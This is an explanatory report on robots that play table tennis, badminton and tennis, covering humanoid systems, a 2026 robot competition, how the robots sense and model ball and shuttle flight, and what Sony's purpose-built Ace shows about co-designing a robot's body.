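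The robot learned from 400 recorded human strokes, each lasting about a second. These covered only some of the places where a ball might arrive, so the team trained a generative model to produce more. A simulated G1 then tried the new strokes, and the team kept only those it could follow without losing control. During training, the program picked the stroke whose hitting point was closest to the one it needed, and the policy adapted that stroke to the ball. The robot learned to smash and to crouch for low shots, but its planner always aimed at the centre of the opponent's side, a target better suited to keeping a rally going than to winning points.

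Table tennis became an official event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Twelve teams used the same full-size humanoid body, so they competed mainly on software. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, reports that a team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the SMASH team 2–0 in the final. An organiser said the robots had about 0.3 seconds to detect the ball, predict its path, choose a response and swing.

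The robots tracked the ball with external cameras rather than their own. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) describes ten high-speed cameras around the table, eight overhead and two near the net. Even the SMASH team, which had designed its system to work without external cameras, used motion capture for the competition because it measured the ball's position and spin more precisely.

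Because every team used the same robot body, they also faced the same physical limits. Balls that landed close to the net were among the hardest to return, because a robot that leaned too far could hit the table or fall. Ping Luo, who leads the SMASH team, saw the robot's near-adult height as an advantage, because recordings of human players needed much less adjustment than they do for a small humanoid.

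The teams played other robots, so their results don't show how they would do against people. In a separate exhibition, another humanoid, the AgiBot Expedition A3, rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning, but they didn't play a scored match.

In the later *PingpongDuo* (2026), two humanoids playing doubles made more than ten hits in a row, taking turns as the rules require. After a shot, a robot could move out of its partner's way and recover its position, covering 2.15 metres in 2.4 seconds. This system also needed motion capture, and it neither measured spin nor included it in its predictions. Ace's engineers treated spin as central, which is probably one of the biggest differences between their robot and the humanoids.

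### Badminton

A shuttlecock weighs only about five grams and slows down quickly in the air. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Badminton*, simulated its flight with:

acceleration = g − k · |v| · v

Here v is the shuttle's velocity, |v| is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and k sets the strength of air resistance. A typical shuttle falls at a steady 6.8 metres per second once air resistance balances gravity, which makes k about 0.21. In flat flight it would lose half its speed every 3.3 metres. This gives a robot more time than it would have if the shuttle kept its initial speed, but the shuttle's path keeps changing and it can arrive anywhere from near the floor to well overhead.

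Cui and colleagues trained a G1 on about half an hour of badminton video. They turned each recorded stroke into a family of related strokes by varying the racket's position, speed and angle. A second policy then learned to combine them. In simulation, the robot returned 88.3% of shuttles. Without the variations, it returned 57% and never played a successful backhand. A policy trained without human movements returned 79% but never played a successful forehand and used about a third more torque.

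In 20 rally trials with a person, the real G1 robot returned 89.4% of shuttles. Its average run was 8.42 successful returns and its longest was 23. The percentages are consistent with 101 returns from 113 shuttles, or a multiple of those numbers, so the sample is much larger than LATENT's 20 tennis shots. The robot jumped to return about one shuttle in seven.

The test was easier because motion capture tracked the shuttle and the robot, and because the team removed the net, partly to keep it from blocking the cameras. Some of the returns might have hit a net. The robot also couldn't choose where to send the shuttle.

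An earlier badminton robot illustrates how a body can limit a skill. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots*, used a humanoid with only five joints in each arm, two fewer than the G1 has. By Dürr's count, five joints are enough to position a racket and angle its face, but leave none to control the speed of the shot. The legs and waist can supply some of that movement, but the robot then has to keep its balance as they move. The robot's trunk was also stiffer than a person's, so the team had to adjust its whole posture when transferring human strokes to it. The robot learned several strokes in simulation, including drop shots. On the real machine, the team demonstrated forehand and backhand lifts, which send the shuttle high.

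| System | Body | How it senses the ball | Training | Opponent and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, table tennis | Factory arm on rails | External cameras | Reinforcement learning, simulation and real play | People; won 13 of 29 matches |
| Ace, table tennis | Purpose-built arm | Twelve external sensors, including three for spin | Reinforcement learning in simulation | Professionals; beat seven of eight in 2026 |
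| HITTER, table tennis | General-purpose humanoid | Motion capture | Path planner and reinforcement learning | A person; rally of 106 shots |
| SMASH, table tennis | Unitree G1 | Cameras on the robot | 400 human strokes, generated strokes and reinforcement learning | Repeated returns, including outdoors |
| Robot Games, table tennis | Same full-size humanoid for all teams | Ten external cameras | Different for each team | Other robots |
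| Cui and colleagues, badminton | Unitree G1 | Motion capture | Half an hour of video and reinforcement learning | People; 89.4% returned, longest run 23 |

### Why table tennis is ahead of tennis

Table tennis is harder than tennis in some ways. A ball moving at 20 metres per second crosses the table in 0.14 seconds, less than a tenth of the time that LATENT's tennis ball would take to travel the length of a court. But machines with good sensors are very good at reacting quickly. Tennis demands much more running, stopping and swinging without falling over, which machines still do badly.

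A table tennis table is about 1.5 metres wide, and a singles tennis court is more than 8. Ace can cover its side by sliding and stretching an arm, and it never has to balance. A tennis robot needs legs or wheels, and the faster it moves, the harder it is to stop in time for a steady swing.

A tennis ball also hits harder. It weighs about 58 grams, compared with 2.7 grams for a table tennis ball. At 30 metres per second, it has about 32 times the momentum of a table tennis ball at 20 metres per second, so its impact disturbs a standing robot much more.

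Sensors are also easier to arrange around a table. A dozen can cover the whole playing area from close by, indoors, where there is no wind. On a tennis court, they would have to cover hundreds of square metres and still locate the ball to within centimetres.

A purpose-built tennis robot could avoid some of these problems. In 2023, researchers described a robot that plays wheelchair tennis with an arm mounted on a motorised wheelchair, which makes balance much easier. A robot like this with sensors and motors as good as Ace's might well beat today's humanoids, though it would still have to cover the court.

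### How much the special body is worth

The case for co-design is that Sony's Ace, the only one of these robots to beat professionals, was designed entirely for the game. Sony also reports that stronger motors allowed more spin and better cameras led to a better simulator. But Ace also had years of development, specialised sensors and repeated matches against strong players. A fair comparison would require retraining Ace's policy for Google's factory arm, keeping Sony's cameras, and counting how many matches it lost. Until someone does that, it is hard to say whether the body or the sensing matters more. Google's robot had the same joint layout, so sensing and training seem at least as important as the arm's basic design.

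The humanoids' advantage is that they can switch between sports. The G1 has played tennis, table tennis and badminton with little change to its body beyond the racket, because its developers could load a new policy for each sport. Ace's specialised body lets it play one game at a higher level, but it would need a new body to play tennis.

In either case, people designed the hardware. Programs determined where to remove material from Ace's arm and searched for good serves, but engineers chose the number of joints, the cameras and the problem to solve. The reinforcement learning that trained Ace's strokes couldn't lengthen its arm or make its motors stronger. Ace's victories are evidence of physical skill and of what human engineers can achieve through co-design, but not that an AI can redesign hardware.

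An AI that could design a robot for one game might still be unable to design machines in general. It would need to know about light arms, spin and fast cameras to build a table tennis robot, but about seals, corrosive chemicals and how to keep dust out to build a machine that replaces pumps in a chip factory. It could use the same simulation and optimisation methods for both, but would have to find out separately where each simulator was wrong. Sony started work on its table tennis robot, Ace, in 2020, and the robot first beat a professional in December 2025. An AI could shorten the design work, but each new version of the arm would still have to be manufactured, checked for safety and tested in matches against people.
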